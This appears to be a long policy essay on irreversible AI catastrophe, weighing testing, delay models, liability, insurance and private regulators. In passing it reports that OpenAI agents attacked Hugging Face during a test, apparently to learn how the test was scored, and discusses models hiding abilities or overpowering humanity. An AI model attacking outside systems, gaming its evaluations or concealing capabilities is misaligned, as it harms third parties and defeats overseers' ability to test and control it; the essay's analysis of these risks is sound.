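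Supporters of the argument can repair the premise by pointing out that an irreversible catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the firm that caused it. The catastrophe would ruin the firm too, which gives it a selfish but limited reason to be careful. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion. A 1% chance of losing everything costs its owners $10 billion on average. If the catastrophe also killed 8 billion people, and we valued each life at only $1 million, the same 1% chance would cost humanity $80 trillion on average, so a developer that considered only its own losses would count about 1/8,000 of the harm.

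Developers can also deceive themselves. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, argues in his essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that when nobody knows how large a future risk is, a group of developers can easily convince itself that it will find a good enough solution.

The fifth premise, that directed testing can find the dangers beforehand, is harder to repair. A government also has only one planet. Its testers study the same systems in similarly safe conditions, and the danger may appear only when conditions are no longer safe. Yudkowsky says that nobody can test a lethal level of superintelligence without risking death, and he opposes building it with anything like modern methods. Anyone who uses his reasoning to support government testing therefore has to explain why the tests would work when he thinks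 they can't.

Governments also have a mixed record in one-shot projects. NASA lost Viking 1 and Mars Observer. Yudkowsky's next example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built after the First World War, which German troops bypassed in 1940 by coming through the Ardennes forest. He also discusses Chernobyl, where a Soviet state reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test. One reader commenting on *Irretrievability* says, without giving a source, that at least two people had calculated beforehand how such a reactor could explode, but their reports were secret. According to this reader, the authorities thought the repair too expensive, so they only forbade operators to let the reactor get close to those conditions, and the control system did not display a figure operators needed to obey the rule. The account needs confirmation, but if it is true, the Soviet state had found the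 danger in time and chose a cheap precaution that did not prevent the explosion.

In another case, a government agency pressed for a launch that a private company's engineers had warned against. Price recounts how, in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied parts of the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets, argued that the weather was too cold for the rubber seals. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers gave in, and the shuttle exploded soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

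A defender of directed testing can answer that a government does not lose sales when it delays a product, and that it can stop every developer in the country at once. Both points are fair, but neither is evidence that a government's tests would detect a danger that a firm's tests had missed. Government agencies can also be under pressure to hurry, as NASA was when it launched Challenger in 1986.

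Governments also learn by trial and error. Bengio observes that lawmakers keep amending laws as companies find loopholes, and he doubts that they would get many chances to do this with a superintelligence. Tests can also be dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a test of a sufficiently powerful system could itself be the critical try. Whoever runs the tests would need to start with systems too weak to escape, which again raises the question of how much the results would apply to stronger systems.

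### Igniting the atmosphere

In at least one case, scientists faced a possible catastrophe of this kind and used theory instead of a trial. In 1942, physicists working on the first atomic bomb worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, heating the air nearby and starting a fire that might spread around the planet. Bostrom calls the first bomb test, in July 1945, the first existential risk that humans created. We now know that such a fire was physically impossible, but he argues that people have to act on what they know at the time.

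In *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a 1946 report from the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller examined whether a nuclear bomb could set the air on fire. Such a fire can spread only if fusing nitrogen releases energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. The physicists did not know exactly how readily nitrogen fuses, so they assumed a rate far higher than seemed plausible. Even at that rate, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, at about 1.6 to 1, at temperatures that no bomb then under consideration could reach. The physicists still wanted more research, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

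This calculation could replace a trial because the physicists had a specific mechanism to examine and reliable laws to describe it. Where they were uncertain, they could assume the worst. AI researchers also have some useful theory, such as the scaling laws Cappelen and colleagues mention, which predict how much a model's accuracy will improve with more computing power. But these laws do not predict what a model will try to do, and nobody can write down the AI equivalent of energy gained and energy lost. Bengio says critics of AI safety cannot offer a method for demonstrably controlling even current systems, let alone a superintelligence.

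An argument from inability comes closest to such a calculation. If a model cannot carry out the steps that a catastrophe would require, its aims do not matter, and testers can make pessimistic assumptions about everything else. The argument works for weak models, as long as they don't hide their abilities. It stops working at Carlsmith's critical try, when safety starts to depend on what the system chooses to do. Developers would then need a theory of the system's motives, and they have none as good as the physics available in 1946.

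Natural events sometimes provide evidence about a risk before anyone runs the experiment. When people feared that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth, physicists answered that cosmic rays have long caused far more energetic collisions without destroying it. Bostrom finds this more reassuring than theory alone, although he warns that an experiment might differ from nature in some way that matters. We have no comparable evidence for superintelligence, because nobody has observed a planet where one appeared.

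Good theories can also be wrong. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. It exploded with the force of 15 million, because one form of lithium in the bomb reacted far more than they had assumed it would. The fallout made people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill, and one of the fishermen died.

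For a risk to the whole planet, the chance of such a mistake may matter more than the theory's result. Suppose a calculation shows that a catastrophe is impossible, but there is a 0.1% chance that the calculation is wrong, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, a hundred times Price's limit. An independent check could lower that figure considerably. But the physicists who studied the atmosphere worked for the secret project that was building the bomb, so few outsiders could have checked their work.

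### What the argument establishes

If irreversible AI failures are likely enough to matter, the single-planet argument is a good one against unguarded trials. Nobody should run a system that might be able to overpower humanity merely because earlier, weaker systems did no lasting harm. This applies equally to a company that wants to sell the system and a government laboratory that wants to use it, and it also applies to running a test that is dangerous enough.

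The case for government control needs several premises that don't follow from humanity having only one planet. Public testers would have to judge the danger better than the developers do, or at least more honestly, and officials would have to act on a bad result even when they were in a hurry themselves. Holding a system back would also have to be worth the benefits that people lose in the meantime.

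Researchers sometimes stop dangerous work voluntarily. Some biologists were working towards mirror bacteria, artificial organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the natural ones. Nielsen reports that many of them later published a warning in *Science* and publicly abandoned the work, because immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria and many species might die out. They decided this from theory, before anyone had made the organism. But AI developers would find it much harder to stop, because most of the mirror bacteria research was driven by curiosity and didn't have billions of dollars in sales depending on it.

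The best reason to involve governments is therefore the one Bostrom gave in 2002, that protecting humanity benefits everyone and a private firm will pay for too little of it. This problem of external harm would exist even if people could recover from the catastrophe, but having only one planet makes it far more serious. It also means that a national testing body could stop a release in its own country while a developer elsewhere exposed everyone to the same risk. Bostrom wrote that respect for national sovereignty is no excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk.

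## How much delay an irreversible risk can justify

If an AI system might do irreversible harm, developers have a reason to delay releasing it. But during the delay, people go without whatever good the system would have done. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out when the delay is justified. Depending on their assumptions, the best course is to launch at once, wait a few months or decades, or never launch.

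### Strong and weak precaution

The precautionary principle has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying sensible measures against a serious danger. Governments adopted a version of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which covers only "cost-effective" measures. Few people object to the weak form, since anyone who insures a house does so without proof that it will burn. But the weak form gives little guidance on how much precaution is enough.

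Thierer rejects the strong form of the precautionary principle, under which nobody may start an activity that could cause serious harm until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including precaution. If a regulator holds back a new medicine until its maker proves it safe, some patients may die without it. The rule would therefore forbid the delay too, since nobody has shown that waiting is safe. Sunstein thought the rule seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

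The same objection applies to AI that could speed up medical research. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. If a superintelligence could prevent just 1% of these deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 620,000 more deaths.

Sunstein still accepted precautions against catastrophes, provided that people also weigh the precautions' drawbacks and the new risks they create. His objection defeats a rule based only on the harm from going ahead, but it doesn't show that any particular delay is too long. That depends on what people gain by waiting.

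### What waiting is worth

A government that dams a wild valley cannot get the valley back, but if it waits, it can still build the dam next year. Waiting has a benefit if the government might learn in the meantime that the valley is worth more than it thought. Economists call this benefit option value, and Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave an early account of it in 1974. It disappears if the government learns nothing by waiting, or if it could later remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost.

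Suppose an AI model would bring society 10 units of benefit in each of two periods, but has a probability *q* of being dangerous, in which case releasing it also causes a loss of 1,000 units. Releasing it now is worth 20 − 1,000*q* units on average.

The developer could instead spend the first period on a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one (real tests make both kinds of error). If the model is safe, the developer releases it in the second period and society gains 10. If it is dangerous, the test usually catches it and the developer doesn't release it, but one time in five the test misses it and the developer does. Testing first is therefore worth 10(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q*(10 − 1,000), or 10 − 208*q*.

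Testing first is the best choice when *q* is between about 1.3% and 4.8%. If *q* is 3%, for example, an immediate release loses 10 units on average, while testing first gains 3.8. Below this range, it is better to release immediately. Above it, even testing first loses on average, because the test misses too many dangerous models, so it is best not to release the model at all.

If the test provides no information, society loses 10 units by waiting one period for a model that is just as risky. It is then best to release the model at once if *q* is below 2%, and otherwise never to release it. With these numbers, even a test that catches some dangerous models is never the best choice if it catches half of them or fewer, because whenever testing is better than immediate release, never releasing the model is better still.

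The size of the loss matters just as much. If it were 1 million units instead of 1,000, testing would be the best option only at risks between about 1 in 80,000 and 1 in 20,000. Immediate release would be better below that range, and never releasing would be better above it. A large enough loss is therefore an argument for a ban, unless someone can design a much better test.

A rival may release its own model while the developer is testing. If the rival's model has the same hidden fault, the harm will occur anyway, and society only loses a period of benefits from the developer's delay. If there is an even chance of this, testing is better than immediate release only when *q* is above about 2.6%, twice the earlier figure. But if the rival's model has different faults, the developer's test still prevents almost as much harm as before. A rival's release is therefore a good reason to skip a test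 only if it would cause the same harm. Requiring both firms to test would remove that reason too, but the rule would not bind a rival in another country.

### Learning while time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may occur, meaning that the new technology proves to have very harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. For example, they suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning.

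As long as nothing bad happens, people grow more confident that nothing will. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of a disaster ahead starts at 20%, and if there is one, it arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. A sector should switch once its extra output this year is worth more than the expected loss from being trapped, so the least dangerous sectors switch first and the most dangerous last.

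Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the harm in a sector would be one to five times its output, and that half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back to the old one. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, adoption should take about 40 years to reach the whole economy. If it improves by 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60.

A better technology can warrant slower adoption because the harm grows with the technology's power, and a trapped sector suffers it forever. At the example's discount rate of 4% a year, a permanent harm that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times the first year's harm, while one that grows by 3.8% has a present value of 500 times. The figure of almost 60 years therefore depends heavily on a growth rate only 0.2 percentage points below the discount rate. When the possible harm is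 smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead.

Firms in this model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm, and they may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI-made disinformation that damages a democracy, so a sector that should wait longest could be among the first to adopt it. A single tax on every use of the technology can slow adoption but can't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could improve matters by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

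The economic model gives only limited support for delaying a frontier AI model. It covers the use of a technology across an economy, not a single release that might kill everyone, and it assumes that society survives the disaster. More importantly, it assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether they use the technology widely or not at all. The economists chose this assumption for simplicity, and they acknowledge that early adoption might either increase the risk or help people learn about it.

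### Learning from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that assumption. He compares "lab learning", which happens without public use, with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only by using AI. In his model, wider use in the first period makes people more likely to notice any harm before the second.

Suppose AI brings 10 units of benefit per period but, if it is harmful, also does 40 units of damage per period. With no way to learn, society should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. Now suppose that full use for one period reveals any harm, and that people can then stop. If the chance of harm is 30%, society loses 2 units on average in the first period. But the 70% chance of gaining 10 units in the second period is worth 7 units, so adoption is worth 5 units overall. Society should therefore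 try the technology if the chance of harm is below 40%.

This is a precise version of the case for trial and error, and it reverses the usual advice. People who are unsure about a technology should adopt it sooner, because they learn from the trial whether to continue. However, this result depends on their being able to stop using the technology.

Early use can reveal whether a technology is harmful, but if adoption is permanent, early adopters can't give it up. Calculations from the payoffs in Gans's model suggest that with a 20% chance of harm, two thirds of the economy should adopt the technology at first, rather than all of it. If the chance is 26%, nobody should adopt it unless they can learn from doing so, in which case a little under half of the economy should. Gans concludes that learning by doing makes optimists more careful about an irreversible technology but can make pessimists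 more willing to try it.

Gans also explains why a laboratory may miss some harms. A test can show what a chatbot tells a student, but not how students and teachers will change their habits once everyone has one. This is a good argument about jobs, schools and misinformation, the harms he has in mind. It applies much less to a system that might overpower humanity, because in his model the people who discover the harm are always there in the second period to act on it.

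Society also needs an alternative if the leading AI design proves harmful. Markets tend to concentrate on a few designs, so Gans suggests that governments fund others.

### Who decides when testing is over

Even if everyone agrees that a trial is useful, a developer and the public may disagree about its results. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models one developer who can sell an AI product to a small group before offering it to everyone. A larger trial is more likely to reveal harm but also exposes people to more of it. The product may harm people who never bought it, and the developer may expect less of this harm than the rest of society does.

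The developer bears only a small share of the external harm, so it runs trials that are too large and then releases some products it should withdraw. Making the developer pay for the damage afterwards solves this problem if it expects as much damage as the public does. Suppose a product would earn 3 units and might do 100 units of damage. The public puts the chance of damage at 5%, so the expected damage is 5 units and the product should not be released. If the developer puts the chance at 1%, it expects to pay only 1 unit and releases the product anyway. A government could correct for this with a tax that depends on the developer's beliefs, but the developer would then pretend to be more worried than it is to pay less.

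Guerreiro and colleagues find that, in their model, a regulator can achieve the best possible outcome by setting the size of the trial and then, after seeing the results, allowing or forbidding the full release. This holds even if the developer cannot pay for all the damage.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the same three economists, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, had reached a different conclusion. They argued that a regulator's approval is not enough. In their model, the developer also chooses how novel its algorithm will be, and a regulator who can only approve or reject the finished product cannot stop the developer from choosing one that is too risky. Compulsory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome if testing is cheap, and developers would not need anyone's permission under that scheme. Everyone in the model has the same beliefs about the danger,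 so no developer is more optimistic than anyone else.

The choice between approval and liability depends partly on whether developers underestimate the danger. The 2025 model also uses society's beliefs as the correct standard, so if officials were too pessimistic and banned useful products, that would count as a success in the model. It also assumes that a trial release can be reversed, which fits a chatbot better than a system that might copy itself beyond anyone's control.

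### Wealth, longer lives and extinction

Stanford economist Charles Jones weighed faster growth against the risk of extinction in a 2024 paper, *The AI Dilemma*. In the paper's scenario, as Bostrom summarizes it, an AI speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year, and society must decide how many years to use it. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer.

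Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth six times that income, and AI would make everyone ten times richer unless it killed them. If every doubling of income improves life by the same amount, people should accept up to a 28% chance of extinction. If each doubling improves life by only half as much as the one before, they should accept up to 13%. Making everyone a hundred times richer would raise the limit to 43% in the first case but only to 14% in the second, because people who already live well would be risking their lives for little gain.

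Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI would help them live longer. Bostrom takes this idea further by comparing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would end ageing and give them about 1,400. On those numbers, launching it at once would lengthen the average life even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone. If it added only 20 years, the highest acceptable chance by the same measure would be 33%.

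People could also delay launching superintelligence while safety research reduces the risk, and Bostrom asks how long they should wait. In his basic model, about 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting and miss the benefit. Suppose safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth every year. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of research lowers it by 5 percentage points, which is far more than enough to justify the wait. If it starts at 5%, the first year lowers it by only half a point, which isn't enough. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay is 9.4 years for an initial risk of 50%, about eight months for 20%, and zero for 5%. After the 9.4 years, the launch would still carry a risk of about 19%.

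These delays depend heavily on how people value the future. If the risk starts at 50% and research reduces it by only 1% a year, an immediate launch is best in the basic model. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before it, the best delay becomes 29 years, because life centuries from now counts for little. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, an immediate launch is best again.

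Bostrom thinks the best plan in many cases is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the real system. This assumes they can study it safely, which Yudkowsky denies. The tests in Bostrom's model are also weak. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time, so the tests identify a terrible system more easily than a moderately dangerous one.

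Bostrom warns that a pause could backfire. If it comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. Research could move to less careful companies or countries. If computers kept improving during the pause, AI might advance suddenly afterwards, before people had a chance to get used to weaker systems.

These calculations count only people who are alive now, which is their greatest limitation. If future generations count too, extinction is a far greater loss than 8 billion deaths, while a delay of a few decades does little harm to humanity as a whole. In 2003, Bostrom himself argued that on this view even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He writes that the 2026 paper does not by itself support any particular policy. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who appears to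 be Bostrom wrote that he would not defend its focus on existing people as the correct view.

A launch that suits one group may be wrong for others, because the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy, who have time to wait. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* reports that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who want to survive should accept a higher risk. Better safety techniques might therefore lead some of them to launch sooner, so the total risk might not fall.

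### Which assumptions matter most

Much of the disagreement about delay is over the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. Acemoglu and Lensman started from a survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10%, then doubled that to 20% to allow for lesser disasters. In the worked example with a loss of 1,000, someone who accepted either figure would not release the model even after it passed the test, while someone who put the risk at 1% would release it immediately.

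People who agree on the probability of an irreversible harm may still disagree about how bad the loss would be. They may differ on whether to count future generations and how much to value a longer or richer life, which are ethical questions that no one can answer with a safety test.

Evidence can help more with the third input, whether people learn by waiting or by using AI. OpenAI discovered failures through limited internal use, which gives Gans some support, but the company did not need a public release to find them. Developers can apparently learn a good deal from small trials, although even these can harm outsiders, as happened with Hugging Face.

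The speed of learning also determines whether a short pause is worthwhile. If safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year, six weeks of it (the minimum length of Anthropic's delay) lowers the risk by only about 1.2% of its current level. At 50% a year, the reduction is about 8%, and at 90% a year about 23%. If a company said before a pause what it hoped to learn and what result would make it wait longer, outsiders would have some way to tell which of these rates was closest.

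## Liability, insurance and licensed private testers

A government can set a goal for AI safety and let others find ways to reach it. It can make developers pay for the harm they cause, require them to buy insurance, or license private firms to check their work. All three give someone a financial reason to look for safer methods, so they keep some of what Hayek valued in competition.

### Lawsuits compared with rules

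In a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell asked when a society should rely on lawsuits to make people careful and when it should rely on rules. Lawsuits work better when firms know more than officials about a danger and how to reduce it. They also tend to cost less to run, since courts act only after someone is harmed. Rules work better when a firm could not pay for all the harm it might do, or when it would probably escape a lawsuit because victims could not trace the harm to it. Shavell thought society should usually use both.

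Frontier AI developers know much more than officials about their models, which favours lawsuits over regulation. But the worst accidents could cost more than a developer could pay in damages, and slow harm to millions of people, like the harm from leaded petrol, seldom leads to a successful claim.

The legal standard also affects which safeguards developers have reason to install. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that in practice courts judge reasonable care largely by comparing a firm with the rest of its industry. If every developer skips the same safeguard, skipping it may look reasonable. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm however careful it was, so it has a reason to install any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents.

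### Firms that cannot pay

A judgment-proof firm could not pay for all the harm it might cause, so the threat of a lawsuit does not fully deter it. For example, a developer worth $50 billion whose model might do $1 trillion of damage can lose only $50 billion, even if a court orders it to pay the full trillion, so it weighs at most 5% of the harm. Like a firm whose accidents mostly hurt outsiders, it will reject many safeguards that are worth far more to society than they cost.

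There is a small effect in the other direction. Safety costs little to a firm that expects to go bankrupt, because it would have lost the money in the bankruptcy anyway. As Shavell noted, this matters less when an accident is unlikely, because the firm will probably keep any money it doesn't spend on safety.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, doubts that inability to pay is the industry's main problem. He asked whether developers could pay $20 billion, which he takes to be about the most that insurers could cover for one company. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, several start-ups could not, and OpenAI might have managed by raising more money. But Trout's figure is based on what insurers can cover, not on how much damage AI might do. Even the richest developers might be unable to pay for a $1 trillion loss, since much of a company's market value would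 disappear after such an accident.

His other argument is harder to answer. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. If the heads of these companies believe that the winner of the race will decide humanity's future, money may not be what restrains or motivates them. This counts against relying on damages alone, however rich the developer is.

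### Paying for near misses

After an irreversible catastrophe, there might be no court and nobody to sue, and money could not repair the loss. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposed that courts charge for the catastrophe in advance. They would award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the actual harm, in smaller cases that came close to catastrophe.

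For example, suppose that releasing a model carelessly creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that we value at $100 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion. The same carelessness also has a 50% chance of causing a minor accident whose victims survive and can sue. If the court adds $20 billion to the compensation in that case, the developer pays an extra $10 billion on average, which matches the expected harm from the catastrophe. In general, the added amount should equal the expected harm from the catastrophe divided by the chance of the minor accident.

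One weakness of the proposal is that the formula can require an award larger than the developer can pay. If the minor accident has only a 10% chance of happening, the award has to be $100 billion. A developer worth $50 billion could pay only half of that, so it would expect to lose at most $5 billion instead of the $10 billion the formula requires. Weil would therefore require developers to carry insurance as well. A second weakness is that there may be no minor accident to take to court if the dangerous fault appears only in systems that can overpower people, as Yudkowsky expects.

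A jury would also have to decide how close a case came to catastrophe. In a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could say that its agents mostly wanted to learn how a test was scored. Hugging Face could answer that agents with the same access but a more harmful goal might have done enormous damage. Both statements would be true, but the jury couldn't use either to put a number on how close the attack came to catastrophe.

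American law is also an obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that Weil wants to drop for risks of this kind. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Under that limit, an accident that did $50 million of damage would support less than $500 million in punitive damages, far below the $20 billion in the example.

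Huge penalties for near misses might also make developers hide them. Aviation took the opposite approach by letting pilots report their mistakes in confidence. Hugging Face itself noticed the 2026 attack, but a developer whose agents misbehaved only on its own computers could keep quiet to avoid a $20 billion penalty. Weil's proposal would work better alongside a law that required developers to report incidents and punished concealment separately.

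### How an insurer can make a developer safer

An insurer that covers accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect a developer's work, charge more for carelessness, make the developer pay part of each loss, or refuse cover until the developer adopts a particular safeguard. Cyber insurers, for example, often require customers to use more than a password to log in.

If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion accident, its insurer expects to pay $20 million a year and has to charge at least that. A safeguard that halves the chance saves the insurer an expected $10 million a year. If the insurer can check that the safeguard works, it can lower the premium, and the developer gains this year from preventing an accident that might be decades away. Otherwise, the premium stays the same and the developer gains nothing this year.

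Insurance can also create moral hazard, making developers careless because someone else will pay for the accident. Trout argues that whether insurers do enough to outweigh this depends on the kind of accident. Firms already have commercial reasons to protect their own customers, so insurers can add little there. Insurers can add most where an accident would be rare, very large and harmful mainly to outsiders. The pollution studies he cites fit this pattern. Cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made firms more careful, while cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made them less so.

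Insurers offer little useful cover. According to Trout, existing policies almost always exclude losses from war-like acts, radiation and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays for any one claim. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI more broadly. In the worst case, where the developer worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, even $20 billion of cover would raise the money at stake only from 5% of the harm to 7%.

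Insurers may also get the price wrong. Trout's review of their record suggests that they handle the dangers they anticipate fairly well but do badly with unforeseen ones. Life insurers, who plan for epidemics, came through COVID-19 without great trouble, but insurers that covered business interruptions lost heavily because they had not foreseen months of lockdowns. Insurers would be similarly unprepared for an AI failure that nobody has imagined.

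### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring a technology that might cause a catastrophe. In the 1950s American utilities were reluctant to build reactors because they could not buy affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators of large reactors to buy as much insurance as the private market offered, then $60 million. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the act limited the industry's liability to the combined $560 million.

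Congress later replaced most of the public money with money from the industry. Today an operator's insurers pay the first $500 million after an accident. If that is not enough, the owners of all American reactors must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress would decide how to handle any damages above that.

The arrangement gives reactor owners a reason to care about one another's safety, since each would pay for an accident at another's plant. It also created a specialised insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases its prices partly on what it finds. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

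A worse accident would exhaust the fund. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at around $190 billion, about twelve times what Price-Anderson provides. The limit on liability therefore leaves victims or taxpayers with the largest losses, which amounts to a subsidy for the industry. Insurers are also not solely responsible for the safety of American reactors, because a federal regulator licenses every plant and can shut it down.

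### The case for a mutual insurer

Trout thinks that governments should require insurance for frontier AI, but that a badly designed rule would do almost nothing. If many companies had to buy small policies for every kind of harm, insurers would exclude catastrophes, pay little attention to each customer and wait to see what went wrong. The largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries.

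Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to buy insurance against named catastrophes, each with perhaps $2 billion or more of cover. Insurers could not exclude chemical or biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and developers could not use a subsidiary. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the amount covered for policies of a few hundred million dollars, and probably to refuse policies much above $500 million.

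To fill the gap, he wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Members pay for one another's accidents, so they have reason to watch one another and to share safety research that no single firm would fund. The developers' engineers could also work temporarily for the mutual, which would ease insurers' shortage of expertise. If developers refused to cooperate, the government could require insurance companies to set up a joint pool and charge higher prices.

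A mutual's members would be the companies whose conduct it was supposed to control, and they might agree on standards that suited them all. Trout warns that under a negligence rule, a dominant insurer has a reason to keep the industry's standards low, because courts compare each firm with its peers. He prefers strict liability partly for this reason. A frontier AI mutual would also have only a handful of members to share losses, whereas the owners of more than 90 reactors share the cost of a nuclear accident.

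A strict insurance requirement could act as a veto, because a developer that nobody will insure would have to stop operating. Trout considers this a failure and designs his plan to avoid it. Some supporters of pre-release approval would consider it useful information, since an insurer that refuses to cover a model at any price has probably concluded that the risk is too large or too poorly understood.

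Trout accepts that nobody can sell insurance against extinction, but he hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely. Weil makes a similar assumption when he uses near misses as a proxy for catastrophe. Neither approach would work as intended if the worst failures had different causes from lesser ones.

### A market for regulators

Insurers check AI developers to protect their own money. Another plan is for private testers to check developers as a business. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first published a design for this in 2019 and describe it in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). Anthropic is one of the companies the testers would check.

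In their design, a government first decides what result it wants, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents with driverless cars. Private companies then apply for licences as regulators and must show that their methods achieve that result. The government then requires developers to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators compete for customers by finding cheaper and better ways to check AI systems. A bank's regulator, for example, might build software that continuously samples the decisions of the bank's AI. The government audits the regulators and enforces rules to keep them honest.

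A private regulator could work in many countries, with a licence from each. Hadfield and Clark do not claim that the approach suits every circumstance, and irreversible catastrophes are a difficult case for it. A government can compare regulators by how many car accidents their customers have, but not by how many catastrophes they allowed. It would have to judge their methods instead, which is the technical task it had hoped to delegate.

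### How to pay the testers

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, used a mathematical model to study what governments should pay private regulators for. In their main example, thorough testing costs a regulator 1 unit more than superficial testing and catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time, while superficial testing never does. Developers can see whether their regulator is thorough before they decide how careful to be, and in the cases of most interest, they behave safely only if it is.

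Paying regulators a bounty of, say, 1.2 units for each unsafe developer they catch does not work. When a regulator becomes thorough, its developers become safe, so it catches nobody and loses the 1 unit it spent on being thorough. A superficial regulator also catches nobody but spends nothing extra. Regulators therefore learn to be superficial and developers learn to be unsafe.

Bova and colleagues call the alternative a vigilant incentive. The government pays every regulator 1.2 units but takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe developer. A thorough regulator now has safe customers, so it keeps the payment and ends up 0.2 units ahead, while a superficial regulator misses its unsafe customers and ends up with nothing. Regulators have a reason to test thoroughly as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of doing so.

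The payment does not always help. If developers would be unsafe however hard anyone checked, even a thorough regulator would miss some of them and often lose its payment. With these numbers it would lose about 0.57 units on average, so it would give up. Where the danger is small and caution takes a lot of time, the payments can also slow down projects that society would prefer to go ahead. Bova and colleagues found that a detection rate of about 60% balanced these errors well, and that private regulators balanced them better than a government regulating developers directly.

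All this assumes that the government eventually finds out which unsafe developers the regulators missed. It would need its own experts to do so, as Bova and colleagues note. If an unsafe developer caused an irreversible catastrophe, the government would find out too late to take back anyone's payment.

### Testers who depend on their customers

Credit-rating agencies show what can happen when firms choose and pay the people who judge them. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks that sold bundles of mortgages paid agencies to rate how safe the bundles were. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could try another agency. In 2006 Moody's, one of the largest agencies, gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of them, according to the official American inquiry into the crisis. The agencies competed with each other and had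 reputations to protect, but the banks that paid them wanted high ratings more than accurate ones.

Governments made the problem worse. Many financial rules required investors to hold highly rated securities, so investors needed the ratings whether or not they believed them. A law that required AI developers to obtain a certificate could create the same kind of demand for certificates.

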